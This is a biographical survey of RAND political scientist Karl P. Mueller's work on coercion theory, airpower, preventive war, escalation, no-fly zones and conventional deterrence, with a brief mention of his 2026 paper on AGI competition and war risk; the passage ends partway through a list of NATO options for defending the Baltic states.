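# Karl P. Mueller: his career and his work on coercion, airpower, preventive war and AI competition

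## Education, teaching air strategists and the theory of coercion, to 2001

Karl P. Mueller is a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit policy research organization. He studies how states use military force, particularly air forces, to change one another's decisions. For most of his career he has written about bombing campaigns, deterrence and why governments start wars, often for readers in the US Air Force.

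Since 2025 Mueller has also written about artificial intelligence, focusing on the risk of war. Some governments may come to believe that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people, will gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. A state that expects to lose such a race has a reason to consider force. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (David Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by that belief as a serious danger to US national security, and draws on what kept the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War stable. Since his doctorate, Mueller had been working on the underlying theory of how one state persuades another not to attack.

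### From Princeton to Maxwell Air Force Base

Mueller studied political science at the University of Chicago and then earned a master's degree and a PhD in politics at Princeton, according to the contributor notes in Phillip Meilinger's *The Paths of Heaven* (1997), a collection on the history of airpower theory. His 1991 dissertation is titled *Strategy, Asymmetric Deterrence, and Accommodation*. "Asymmetric deterrence" usually refers to a weaker state's efforts to keep a stronger one from attacking. He taught at Kalamazoo College and the University of Michigan, and in 1994 he became professor of comparative military studies at the School of Advanced Airpower Studies, at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama.

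The small, selective school, founded in 1990, took 27 officers a year from all the US services for a one-year master's degree meant to turn them into air strategists. The typical student was an aviator who had been promoted early and already held a master's degree. The courses covered military and airpower theory, political science, economics, history and technology. Every student wrote a thesis, took a long oral examination and participated in war games. Half of the eight faculty members were civilians. Graduates went back to operational units or on to senior staffs, including those in the Pentagon, so what they learned about coercion had some chance of influencing war plans. The school now has "Air and Space" in its name and has grown to 16 faculty and 45 students, according to Air University's *Richard R. Muller*, the biography of its dean of academics.

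Its staff knew that an earlier generation of Air Force teachers had made mistakes. In the closing chapter of Meilinger's collection, the historian I. B. Holley argues that instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained American air officers between the world wars, confused supposition with fact. They assumed that bombers could defend themselves and hit precise targets, and they did not ask the questions that might have shown otherwise. Mueller's work in the 1990s shows much of the same suspicion of untested theories of bombing.

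His own chapter in that book is about nuclear strategy, and Holley points out a paradox in it. Land-based missiles accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles make a crisis more dangerous, because they threaten a first strike and are themselves easy to hit. Missiles on submarines were less accurate and threatened cities instead, but they made a crisis safer because they would survive an attack and neither side gained by hurrying.

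He also wrote the opening chapter, on the break-up of Yugoslavia and the destruction of Bosnia, for Robert Owen's *Deliberate Force*, Air University's study of the NATO air campaign there. In 2001 he and Lieutenant Colonel Peter Hays published an article on the Air Force's plans for space. He moved to RAND the same year. According to the author note in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, his primer for officers, he was to join its Washington office as an associate political scientist. His later RAND books, listed in the Online Books Page's *Books by Karl P. Mueller*, cover subjects that include preventive attack, escalation and the air war in Libya. He wrote several of them with colleagues.

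### What counts as coercion

Mueller published his theory in two works, both about when force, threatened or applied, makes an adversary change its behaviour, and what bombing can contribute. "Strategies of Coercion: Denial, Punishment, and the Future of Air Power" is a 47-page article published in the journal *Security Studies* in spring 1998. The primer, a shorter teaching text, covers many of the same subjects and refers readers to the article for the detail. The Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review* printed it in November 2001, and a journal in New Delhi reprinted it in 2007.

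Mueller defines coercion as getting an adversary to choose what the coercer wants by making that choice look better than the alternative. A government that surrenders under bombardment while it still has an army has been coerced, because it could have fought on. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was instead an example of what Mueller calls destruction, or pure force. Israel wanted the reactor gone, and presumably did not expect the raid to persuade Iraq to stop wanting nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks destruction is rarely the final aim of a war. Most states at war want the enemy to give in, since fighting on until the enemy has nothing left is very expensive.

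Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is persuading a state not to do something it otherwise might, as when a country stations troops on its border to dissuade a neighbour from invading. Compellence is persuading a state to do something it otherwise would not, or to stop something it has begun, as when an air force bombs a country until its government gives up a province. Compellence tends to be harder, partly because governments dislike reversing a policy already under way. Mueller treats the distinction as fairly unimportant, though. When a defender tries to halt an invasion in progress, one can equally say that it is compelling the invader to stop or deterring it from going further.

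A second distinction, between punishment and denial, concerns how the pressure works. Punishment threatens harm that outweighs the adversary's expected gains, but leaves its ability to act largely intact. Mueller's example is the American air strike on Libya in 1986. Denial makes the action look unlikely to succeed, as when a defender bombs an invader's troops and supply lines to convince the invading government that its offensive will fail. A campaign of pure destruction might involve the same bombing, since the surest way to convince people that they will lose is usually to make it true. But denial works only if the enemy draws that conclusion and acts on it.

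The same logic separates deterrence from defence. A secret weapon can help defend a country but cannot deter anyone, while a dummy weapon can deter an attack but is useless once fighting starts. Mueller's example is the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would have deterred any attack if Moscow had not delayed announcing it.

More unusually, Mueller counts rewards as a form of coercion. He concedes that this sounds odd, because people would ordinarily call a threat of dismissal coercion but not an offer of extra pay for overtime. But the target is choosing between complying and resisting, and a coercer can make complying more attractive as well as make resisting worse. Mueller returns to denial, punishment and positive inducements as the three strategies in his work on averting attacks over AI.

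### The coercion calculus

Mueller puts all this into one inequality, which he offers in a footnote to readers "who are not afraid of algebra". The dissertation has a longer version that he describes as more tedious. In slightly plainer notation than his, an adversary should comply when:

B(comply) − C(comply) > P × [B(win) − C(win)] + (1 − P) × [B(lose) − C(lose)]

B and C are the benefits and costs the adversary expects, and P is its estimate of the chance that resistance will succeed. The left side is the value of giving in. The right side is the value of resisting, averaged over the chances of winning and losing. Punishment raises the costs on the right, denial lowers P, and rewards or reassurance raise the left side. Occasionally a coercer can reduce B(win) instead, for example by threatening to wreck the factories that an invader hopes to capture.

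Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has seized a province and is deciding whether to withdraw. Withdrawing is worth −10 to the state, fighting and losing is worth −40, and fighting and winning is worth 80 (100 for the province minus 20 in losses). If it thinks its chances are even, fighting is worth 20 on average, so it stays and fights. A coercer can change that decision by adding more than 30 to the state's losses from fighting, whether it wins or loses, or by lowering its estimate of its chance of winning to below one in four.

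If the province is worth 400 instead, the extra punishment needed rises from 30 to 180. Denial also becomes harder, because the state's estimated chance of winning must now drop to about 7 percent. But once the state thinks it has no chance at all, the value of the province stops mattering. This is why Mueller claims that denial becomes more important as the stakes rise.

Denial alone can also fail if the enemy's leaders think withdrawal would be worse than defeat. Suppose withdrawal would cost 50, perhaps because they expect to be overthrown if they order it, while certain defeat would cost only 40. They would fight on even without hope of winning. Mueller's rule of thumb for success has four conditions. The enemy should believe that victory is impossible and that holding out will not bring better terms, such as a negotiated compromise. The other two conditions address the problem of leaders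 who prefer defeat to withdrawal. Surrendering now must look better than surrendering later, and the demands must be at least minimally acceptable in themselves. Mueller calls the rule imperfect. Small demands may succeed without all four conditions, but failing to meet any one of them may be enough to make a strategy fail.

The coercer's demand is therefore the most important part of the theory. Mueller is impatient with commentators who treat it as news that weak pressure fails to win huge concessions, and he gives the example of the American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

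Credibility, or how far the target believes the threat, also matters, but a threat need not be wholly believable. Even a small chance of nuclear attack can be frightening enough. Another advantage of denial is that the enemy has less reason to suspect a bluff, because the damage done to its forces still helps the coercer win by fighting if coercion fails. Carrying out a purely punitive threat brings no such benefit, so the target may well doubt that the coercer will do it if the coercer would lose a lot by doing so.

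The inequality is more useful for organizing questions than for making predictions. Nobody can observe the quantities in it, and Mueller admits that even long after a crisis it can be difficult to tell whether coercion worked, since a state that did not attack may never have meant to. He also warns that bureaucratic inertia and emotion nearly always make coercion slower than a rational model would suggest, and that the stakes tend to grow during a conflict as people die and leaders tie their reputations to winning. The model requires only that governments not be completely irrational, and he thinks such governments are very rare.

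### Bombing, and the argument with Pape

In applying the theory to air campaigns, Mueller finds the most useful advice in the work of the political scientist Robert Pape. Planners should begin with the mechanism, the chain of events by which an attack is supposed to produce a political result, and only then choose targets. Mueller thinks that much of the history of airpower theory consists of strategies whose mechanisms were wrong or barely worked out. Theorists imagined enemy societies as fragile, but economies and morale have mostly proved resilient under bombing. They looked for a few targets whose loss would make the enemy collapse. They treated a government as a single actor, although its factions may respond quite differently to the same attack, or assumed that bombing would stun a nation as it stuns a soldier. Mueller thinks critical targets can exist, but that finding them takes serious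 study of the particular enemy rather than a standard list.

Mueller and Pape largely agree up to this point, but they disagree about punishment. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) is the book behind the claim that denial works best and punishment rarely succeeds. Fandom's *Robert Pape, Bombing to Win (1996)*, a set of reading notes on the book, also lists his claim that "risk" strategies fail. These strategies raise the damage step by step so that the enemy fears what comes next. Pape also rejects decapitation, which means attacks on the enemy's leadership. He advises using aircraft together with ground forces against enemy armies, and he regards threats to civilians as wasteful and immoral. He separates deterrence from coercion, whereas Mueller treats deterrence as a form of coercion.

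Mueller replies that Pape's case that punitive conventional bombing never works depends on the stakes being extremely high. The inequality implies that punishment will nearly always fall short when the target has to give up something it values enormously, so a researcher who looks only at such wars will learn little about whether a limited raid can win a limited concession. On this view, Pape is right about major wars but states his conclusion too broadly.

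That seems logically right, and it leaves Pape's practical advice for major wars untouched. It is less clear how much room it opens up for punishment elsewhere. The primer cites the 1986 raid on Libya to show what punishment is, without claiming that the raid worked, and it gives no example of punitive bombing winning a concession. Mueller also points out that a single attack usually punishes and denies at once, since bombing an arms factory hurts the people around it and bombing a city damages the war effort. Both he and Pape therefore have to use judgement when they credit a surrender to one strategy or the other, and a table of wins and losses can hide how much judgement was involved.

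A rougher objection came from within the Air Force's own institutions. In a review published by Air University, the reviewer accuses Pape of a bias against strategic bombers that led him to judge air operations in isolation. The reviewer argues that denial failed in both theatres of the Second World War, because surrender came only after decisive victories, and that combined air, land and sea campaigns win wars. The charge of isolation is hard to reconcile with Pape's advice to pair air power with ground forces. The point about the Second World War is stronger, though Mueller's distinctions can accommodate it. The Allies fell back on destruction when coercion failed against Germany, and Mueller counts the chance to do so among the attractions of denial.

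Mueller holds that even a good strategist cannot always make coercion work. Sometimes the coercer lacks the means, and occasionally no state or group of states could apply enough pressure. He wanted his students to recognize those cases beforehand and tell their superiors that the job called for another instrument or a policy other than coercion.

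## Preventive war and escalation: the RAND studies of 2001 to 2008

Mueller moved to RAND in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy declaring that the United States would sometimes attack first against terrorists and against "rogue states" seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Officials called this preemption. They reasoned that terrorists who want to die as martyrs do not fear retaliation, and that the rulers of rogue states take risks the Soviet leadership would not have taken. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq.

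The Air Force wanted to know what the new doctrine would require of it, so it commissioned a study from Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as its research centre. The result was *Striking First* (2006), by Mueller, Jasen Castillo, Forrest Morgan, Negeen Pegahi and Brian Rosen. The study examined when striking first is worth considering, how often the United States was likely to do it, and what that meant for the armed forces. It did not try to judge whether the doctrine was wise, since others had already argued about that at length.

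### Preemptive and preventive attack

The public argument was partly about how new the policy was. In *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, William Keller and Gordon Mitchell describe critics who thought it a reckless break with established doctrine and defenders who thought it a timely update of an old principle of self-defence. The RAND team argues that the United States had always been prepared to preempt an imminent attack, but that the claim that it might also need to launch preventive attacks was new.

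A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and that it would do better by striking first. It attacks preventively when the danger is further off but it would rather fight now than later, usually because the enemy is growing stronger. German leaders had both motives in 1914. They thought industrialization would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, which was a reason to fight that year rather than later. Once the July crisis began, they also wanted to strike before France and Russia were ready.

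Preemption and prevention require different knowledge. A government considering preemption can usually estimate the enemy's existing forces, but must quickly work out whether the enemy intends to use them. A government considering prevention has more time but must forecast the enemy's future strength. Its belief that the enemy will attack one day tends to rest on a general theory about rising powers or dangerous regimes, so better intelligence cannot settle whether that belief is correct.

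The team uses "anticipatory attack" for both preventive and preemptive attacks, because borderline cases are common and the reasoning is similar. The attacker's motive must be defensive. Pearl Harbor does not count, because Japan wanted to cripple American power in the Pacific so that it could conquer Southeast Asia. A war fought merely to avoid relative decline does not count either, although many historians would call it preventive, and Mueller himself used the term more loosely in 2025. By this definition, the invasion of Iraq was preventive, but the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan was neither preventive nor preemptive, because al Qaeda had already attacked.

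### When striking first makes sense

Two things determine how attractive an anticipatory attack looks. One is the first-strike advantage, meaning how much better off the state expects to be if it attacks than if it lets the enemy attack at a time of its choosing. The other is how certain the enemy's attack is. The RAND team presents these as the two axes of a diagram, and concedes in a footnote that the diagram leaves out a third quantity, how much worse attacking is than continued peace. With that included, the choice can take the same form as Mueller's coercion calculus. A state should strike first when:

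A > p × S + (1 − p) × Q

A is the value of attacking, S the value of suffering the enemy's attack, Q the value of peace, and p the chance that the enemy will attack if left alone. As an invented example, suppose peace is worth 0, attacking −30 and suffering an attack −100. Attacking first is then worthwhile if the chance of an enemy attack is above 30 percent. If attacking were instead worth −90, nearly as bad as suffering an attack, the chance would have to be above 90 percent.

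This helps to explain why governments that fear an attack rarely preempt it. During the Cuban missile crisis, war with the Soviet forces in Cuba looked so dangerous that the Kennedy administration had good reason to try any alternative that might work. Political damage also reduces the value of attacking. In October 1973 Israel decided not to preempt Egypt because it feared the diplomatic consequences, and Egypt and Syria attacked. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose work the team discusses, counts only three preemptive wars since 1815: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, replies that there have been more, that they were devastating and that they could happen again.

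The book has twelve case studies from 1945 to 2002. Four concern the United States and other states, including American decisions not to attack the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. Four concern Israel and its neighbours, and four concern operations against militant groups, such as the 2002 American missile strike on al Qaeda in Yemen. The attack went ahead in eight of the twelve cases, but that proportion means little because the team chose cases for their relevance to American policy and warns against calculating success rates from them. The team left out the Iraq war, which had made the subject urgent, because it was too recent to treat accurately.

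The Six-Day War is the team's model of preemption. Israel's leaders expected a coordinated assault by their Arab neighbours. Israel had little territory to fall back on, so absorbing the first blow would have been very damaging, while a surprise attack offered large gains. Israel struck Egypt and then Syria, wrecked the Arab air forces, and soon held the Sinai, the Golan Heights and the West Bank. The decision was comparatively easy because both the certainty of the threat and the advantage of striking first seemed high. The team defines preemption by what the attacker believes, so the war would count as preemptive even if Egypt had not finally decided to attack.

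Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor was preventive because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack. Mueller had earlier used the raid as an example of destroying a threat rather than coercing an enemy. Israel could not be sure that deterrence would fail if Iraq did build a bomb, but the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous, and it was running out of time to stop the programme by force. The bombers destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then became very good at protecting its weapons programmes from attack, which made another such raid harder.

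In the team's comparison, the threat the Bush administration faced from Iraq in 2003 was probably both less likely and less severe than the one Israel had faced, the intelligence was probably worse, and no opportunity to act was about to disappear. But the invasion promised to remove the problem permanently, and its other benefits at first looked considerable.

### The law of striking first

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force, except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked. According to the RAND team, most accept a narrow right to strike first, based on a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that rebels against British rule in Canada were using from the American side. Daniel Webster,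 the US secretary of state, later argued that self-defence requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming". In its strict form, this test requires near certainty that an armed attack is imminent, so it can allow preemption but not preventive war.

The September 11 attacks show the weakness of the strict test. Nobody knew they were imminent until they had happened, so the law would never have allowed the United States to forestall them. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt proposes that a state should be able to act in its last window of opportunity, even if the attack is some way off, as long as it is nearly certain that the attack is coming. The Bush administration wanted to accept more uncertainty when the potential harm was greater, but the team found little support for that among legal scholars.

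Illegality might not stop a determined government from attacking. The team cares about the law mainly because an attack that looks illegal also tends to look illegitimate, and the attacker loses allies and support as a result.

### Conclusions for American policy

The team expected the United States to consider anticipatory attacks more often than in the past but to launch large ones rarely. Governments do not notice many threats early enough to strike first. A state powerful enough to strike first easily can usually deter or defend instead. Ending a nuclear programme for good generally means replacing the government that wanted it, and the occupation of Iraq was showing how expensive that could be. The failure to find the expected weapons in Iraq would also make the next such warning harder to believe.

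Striking first was therefore a "niche contingency" that the Air Force should be able to carry out but should not design itself around. In a short brief on the research, *What is the Future of Striking First in U.S. National Security Strategy?*, Morgan, Castillo and Mueller (2006) likewise expected that the new emphasis on striking first would not change American military power to a comparable degree.

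The RAND team also warned that a preventive attack may frighten some governments out of seeking nuclear weapons but persuade others that they need them quickly. The team was not surprised that Libya was more willing than Iran to give up its programme after the invasion of Iraq. Other states may also find preventive war easier to justify once the United States has claimed the right to it. An enemy that expects an American attack has a strong reason to strike first, because threats of retaliation do little to deter leaders who already expect to lose everything.

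### What escalation is

In 2004 an Air Force war game got out of control and surprised both the players and the people running it. Similar things had happened in other major games, so the Air Force asked RAND to investigate. Morgan led the work and wrote RAND's study of escalation, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), with Mueller, Evan Medeiros, Kevin Pollpeter and Roger Cliff. Thomas Schelling, whose books from the 1960s had shaped much of the field, reviewed the draft.

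*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A small change can therefore be an escalation if one side sees it as significant, and more bombing of the same kind may not be. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target simply because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

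Thresholds like this exist in people's minds and change over time. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare caused a sensation in the First World War but was hardly a surprise in the Second. Ethnic cleansing, by contrast, was once a routine part of European wars but came to be seen as a crime, and it hardened NATO's resolve over Kosovo in 1999. Some thresholds do not exist until someone crosses them. The RAND authors doubt, for example, that even American leaders know how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites.

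In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. The authors think this image is misleading, because nobody climbs a ladder by accident. They prefer the image of a climber descending a treacherous slope, who may need to go lower to make progress but can also slip. A conflict can escalate vertically, through new weapons or targets; horizontally, into new territory; or politically, through wider war aims or looser rules about harming civilians.

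### How it happens

The authors consider the cause of escalation more useful to know than its direction. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state knowingly crosses a threshold. Its motive may be instrumental, as when Germany used gas to try to break the deadlock of the trenches. It may also be suggestive, meaning that the act is a signal of worse to come, as with the gradually intensifying American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965.
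- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state does something on purpose without realizing that the enemy will see it as escalation.
- **Accidental escalation:** something happens that leaders never intended. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, the British bombed Berlin the following night, and this contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The authors' main example of inadvertent escalation is China's entry into the Korean War. In 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and then advanced into the North. Officials considered the possibility that China would intervene, but dismissed it. Beijing had tried to communicate that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realize that Washington had missed the message. Chinese troops crossed into Korea and pushed the UN forces back, and the war went on for two more years.

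Thomas Christensen's work with Chinese records suggests that the trigger for China's entry into the Korean War was the American advance across the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. Historians had long assumed that it was the later approach to the Yalu River, on China's border. If Christensen is right, American leaders crossed the threshold well before their forces neared the Yalu. Reiter includes the same episode in his list of preemptive wars. The two descriptions are compatible, because an advance that Washington did not regard as a threat to China gave Beijing a reason to strike first.

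Each mechanism of escalation needs a different remedy. Deterrence can prevent deliberate escalation, and Mueller and his co-authors favour denial over punishment alone because, as Mueller had argued earlier, it is more credible. Preventing inadvertent escalation requires finding out where the enemy's thresholds lie and making one's own clear, because deterrence cannot stop a state that does not realise it is escalating. Preventing accidental escalation requires training, firm command and sensible rules of engagement.

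These remedies can work against one another. Forces on high alert may deter an attack but make accidents more likely. Announcing a threshold can reveal a weakness, or invite the enemy to act in ways that make it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. The authors acknowledge such trade-offs but offer no general way to resolve them, and probably could not, because so much depends on the particular enemy.

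They are sceptical of "escalation dominance", the ability to raise the stakes in ways the enemy cannot match, which some American officers saw as the answer. A committed enemy usually finds some way to respond. Dominance is easiest to achieve against weak states without nuclear weapons, but escalation is least worrying in those cases.

### Weapons in space

The authors worried about American satellites because US forces rely on them heavily and can do little to protect them, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them early. Weapons in orbit could increase the danger if they were both threatening and easy to hit. Mueller had already examined the debate over such weapons in *Totem and Taboo* (2003), an article in the journal *Astropolitics*. He complained that the participants caricatured one another as naive pacifists or rabid warmongers, and he sorted them into six schools of thought instead.

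Three schools want to keep weapons out of space. Idealists object on principle, internationalists fear that space weapons would make relations between states less stable, and nationalists think the United States in particular would be worse off. The other three schools favour space weapons. The "preemptive" school expects someone to deploy them and wants the United States to be first, utilitarians regard them as useful military tools, and hegemonists see them as a way to secure American dominance. Mueller rejects most of the arguments that weapons in space are inevitable, which weakens the preemptive school most because its case depends on those arguments.

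### Managing escalation with different enemies

With China, the RAND authors feared inadvertent escalation most. American and Chinese military doctrine both favoured surprise, speed and deep strikes, and each side seemed to assume it would dominate the other before escalation became a problem. The RAND authors advised American leaders to control their own forces closely, to study Chinese thresholds before planning attacks, and to say plainly which Chinese actions would be unacceptable.

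New nuclear powers such as North Korea are more likely to miscalculate. They have little experience of handling nuclear weapons, and their arsenals may be too small to survive a first strike, so in a crisis they may feel that they must use the weapons or lose them. The authors recommend more explicit warnings and better missile defences, but also reassurance, because a government that expects to be overthrown whatever it does has no reason to hold back. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the 2002 strategy, since talk of striking first may encourage the attacks it is supposed to prevent.

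Deterrence works worst against insurgents and terrorists, who are hard to find and therefore hard to threaten. In the conflicts the authors studied, states with far stronger armies often won battles without getting closer to their political goals. Force was most useful when it protected local people, and large offensives tended to help the insurgents. Against jihadist groups, the authors recommend relying on courts, diplomacy and foreign aid where possible.

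They advised the Air Force to treat the enemy's thresholds as an intelligence priority, to acknowledge in its doctrine that shock and rapid dominance do not suit every limited war, and to teach escalation management in its schools. They specifically named the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, where Mueller had taught.

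## Airpower and conventional deterrence, 2011 to 2025

In February 2011 Libyans around Benghazi rebelled against the dictator Muammar Qaddafi, and his army moved to crush them. The UN Security Council approved the use of airpower to protect civilians but ruled out foreign ground troops. From March to October a coalition of NATO members and partner states bombed Qaddafi's forces, and the rebels overthrew him. The coalition suffered no casualties and spent a few billion dollars, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were killing thousands of people and costing hundreds of billions. Western governments and air forces wanted to know whether they could do the same elsewhere.

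### The air war in Libya

*Precision and Purpose* (2015) is RAND's study of the campaign, written for the US Air Force. Mueller edited the book and wrote its first and last chapters. Most of the other chapters cover one country's air force or a small group of them, from the American and British to the Swedish and Arab. Each author explains why the country took part, what its aircraft did, and what it learned or should have learned. This design suits the war because allied aircraft made up a larger share of the total than in any other war the United States had fought since 1945.

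Mueller compares Libya with four earlier campaigns in which aircraft operated for a time without working closely with their own countries' ground troops. The weapon figures for Iraq and Serbia cover only American weapons.

| Campaign | Sorties (flights) | US share of sorties | Bombs and missiles | Share guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 118,700 | 85% | 227,000 | 6% |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 3,500 | 66% | 1,000 | 69% |
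| Serbia, 1999 | 38,000 | about 39% | 23,300 | 29% |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 23,900 | 86% | 17,500 | 57% |
| Libya, 2011 | 26,300 | 27% | 7,642 | 100% |

The closest precedent is Afghanistan, where American aircraft helped the Northern Alliance, a local opposition force, rout the Taliban before large US Army units arrived. Mueller calls this approach "aerial intervention," in which outsiders fight mainly or only from the air and local forces fight on the ground.

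In Libya the coalition began by destroying Qaddafi's air force and air defences and attacking the troops advancing on the rebels. This kept the rebellion alive and gave the rebels time to build an effective army, with training, equipment and advice from abroad, and to go on the attack while the bombing continued. The authors could write little about the foreign advisers and liaison officers who helped the rebels, because the governments involved were not yet willing to discuss that work. This is a significant gap in a study of how aircraft and ground forces fought together.

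Mueller credits airpower with making the rebels' victory possible, and he titled his last chapter "Victory Through (Not By) Airpower". By his earlier definitions, the campaign succeeded more by destruction than by coercion, since Qaddafi never chose to give in.

The campaign also exposed shortages in the allies' forces. The United States flew only about a quarter of the sorties, but it provided most of the air refuelling, surveillance and intelligence analysis, and carried out most of the attacks on air defences. The study's recommendations, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Precision and Purpose*, advise the allies to fill these gaps and airmen to tell national leaders plainly what airpower cannot do.

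### The collapse of Libya

Libya's second civil war is an obvious objection, but the book deliberately does not judge whether the intervention was worthwhile in the long run. Mueller's reasons are that the final outcome was still unknown and that Libya's later politics show little about what aircraft can achieve in a campaign.

He addressed the objection more directly in a short essay, Leading Edge Airpower's *Was the Air War in Libya a Victory?* (2015). He argues that military success gave Libyans a chance to build a better state, but that the rebels wasted it and the intervening governments did little to help. More help might have worked, as it had in the Balkans in the 1990s, though Iraq and Afghanistan showed that heavy spending does not guarantee success. He thinks governments can use the Libyan approach again without leaving so quickly.

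This is a reasonable defence of the air campaign, but it weakens the case for Libya as a cheap model. The few billion dollars covered only the removal of the regime, and a government that stayed to help afterwards would spend much more. Mueller also calls Libya close to a best case because of its geography, its weak regime, the politics of the time and the character of the rebels. He expects the main difficulty elsewhere to be finding local partners who are both competent and acceptable.

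### No-fly zones

In 2013, when some people were proposing a no-fly zone for Syria, RAND published *Denying Flight*, a short report in which Mueller defines a no-fly zone as a policy by which an outsider openly bans some or all flights over a territory and undertakes to intercept or punish violators. The threat is conditional, so an aircraft that stays on the ground should be safe. In Libya, the coalition destroyed aircraft whether or not they flew and also bombed the army, though many people called the intervention a no-fly zone. Mueller writes that calling it a successful one is like describing the defeat of Nazi Germany as a successful naval blockade.

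He compares two ways to keep an enemy's aircraft out of the sky. The first is to patrol the area and shoot down violators, as NATO did over Bosnia from 1993. This is a form of deterrence, and a fairly small force can do it if the enemy is afraid to fly. But the patrols may have to continue for years, and air defences can ambush them at any time. The second is to destroy the enemy's aircraft, airfields and air defences at the outset, as in Libya. This is brute force, and it takes far more effort at first but makes the later patrols easier and safer.

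In 2011 American military leaders declared that any no-fly zone over Libya would have to begin with such an attack, although earlier zones had not. Mueller points out that this claim at first helped opponents of intervention by making a no-fly zone look like a much bigger step. As support for intervention grew, the claim helped those who wanted more forceful action, and it protected the air forces from having to operate under tight restrictions.

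The no-fly zones over Iraq between 1991 and 2003 show how much a zone's effect depends on the balance of forces on the ground. American and allied aircraft patrolled the north to protect the Kurds and the south to protect the Shia population, flying about 75,000 sorties in the north and 150,000 in the south. The Kurds were well armed, but Saddam Hussein's opponents in the south could not defend themselves against his army, and the southern zone did little to stop him suppressing them. Most governments that might face a no-fly zone rely mainly on their armies, so Mueller expects a ban on flying to change the outcome only when the two sides are fairly evenly matched.

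A government may also impose a zone to coerce the enemy, weaken it, prepare for a later war, show sympathy for the victims, or commit itself to doing more. Mueller thinks coercion is perhaps the hardest of these. The harm to the enemy is usually modest and builds up slowly, so the enemy has little reason to give in quickly. A government that imposes a zone to show sympathy can find it hard not to escalate once it has condemned the enemy and failed to stop it.

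Mueller concludes that countries should rarely use a no-fly zone on its own. In Syria, most of the firepower hitting rebels and civilians came from the ground. When he answered questions for RAND's *A No-Fly Zone Over Syria* in October 2015, politicians were also proposing a "safe zone" for displaced people. He said a safe zone would above all need a large, competent ground force to guard its borders and police it, and that protection from air attack would be "a comparatively minor matter". Russia had recently increased its forces in Syria and could give the Syrian army modern anti-aircraft missiles, which would make air patrols much more dangerous.

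### How conventional forces deter

Libya, Serbia and the Taliban were weak enemies, and American leaders expected to beat each of them with acceptable losses. By 2018, US strategy documents had shifted their focus to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Mueller argued in *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (2018) that the harm to the United States from a war with any of them would probably far outweigh the value of winning, so the main task of its armed forces was to prevent one. Nuclear threats would not be enough, because few people would believe that Washington would use nuclear weapons over less than vital interests.

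Conventional deterrence relies on the harm an attacker would suffer in ordinary battle, such as dead soldiers, lost equipment and the political damage of a failed campaign. It can work by denial or by punishment. Switzerland's Cold War defence plans relied on punishment, because the Swiss could not hope to defeat a great power but could inflict heavy losses on an invader.

Mueller takes his central claim about why deterrence fails from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, whose *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) examined twentieth-century wars. Mearsheimer found that modern states rarely start wars with each other unless they see a way to win quickly and with fairly small losses. They usually avoid a long war of attrition even if they expect to win it. Mueller cautions that many states that could win easily never start a war, so deterrence can hold even if the enemy can still imagine an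 easy victory. But he thinks a defender who removes that prospect can be fairly confident of peace.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, which may be wrong. In 1941 Japan's leaders could not bear to abandon their war in China, and they persuaded themselves that a series of rapid attacks would demoralize the Americans and British into accepting an armistice. The example supports Mearsheimer's rule but also makes it harder to apply, because leaders who badly want a war can talk themselves into expecting a short one. Mueller therefore argues that the defender should leave even an eager and persuasive enemy general unable to make a convincing case for an easy victory.

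Deterrence can also fail if military preparations frighten a rival so much that peace looks worse than war, so Mueller again recommends reassurance. In a later chapter for a Dutch yearbook of military studies, he describes Iraq's failure to deter the American invasion in 2003 as the most consequential failure of deterrence between states in two decades.

### The Baltic states and Taiwan

Mueller's main case is a possible Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. In 2018 he thought Russia had no plan to attack them and strong reasons not to. But Russia could send about 22 brigades against fewer than nine defending brigades, most of them lighter, and might reach the Baltic capitals within days. Its leaders could then hope that NATO would hesitate and eventually accept the result.

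The later chapter compares four threats that NATO could make:

- It could station enough troops in the region to stop an invasion, which would take many more than it had there.
- It could make the invaders suffer such heavy losses that even a successful invasion would not be worthwhile. Mueller calls this "punitive resistance".
- It could strike valuable targets in Russia or Russian forces elsewhere.
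- It could accept early defeat, then mobilize its larger forces and retake the territory.

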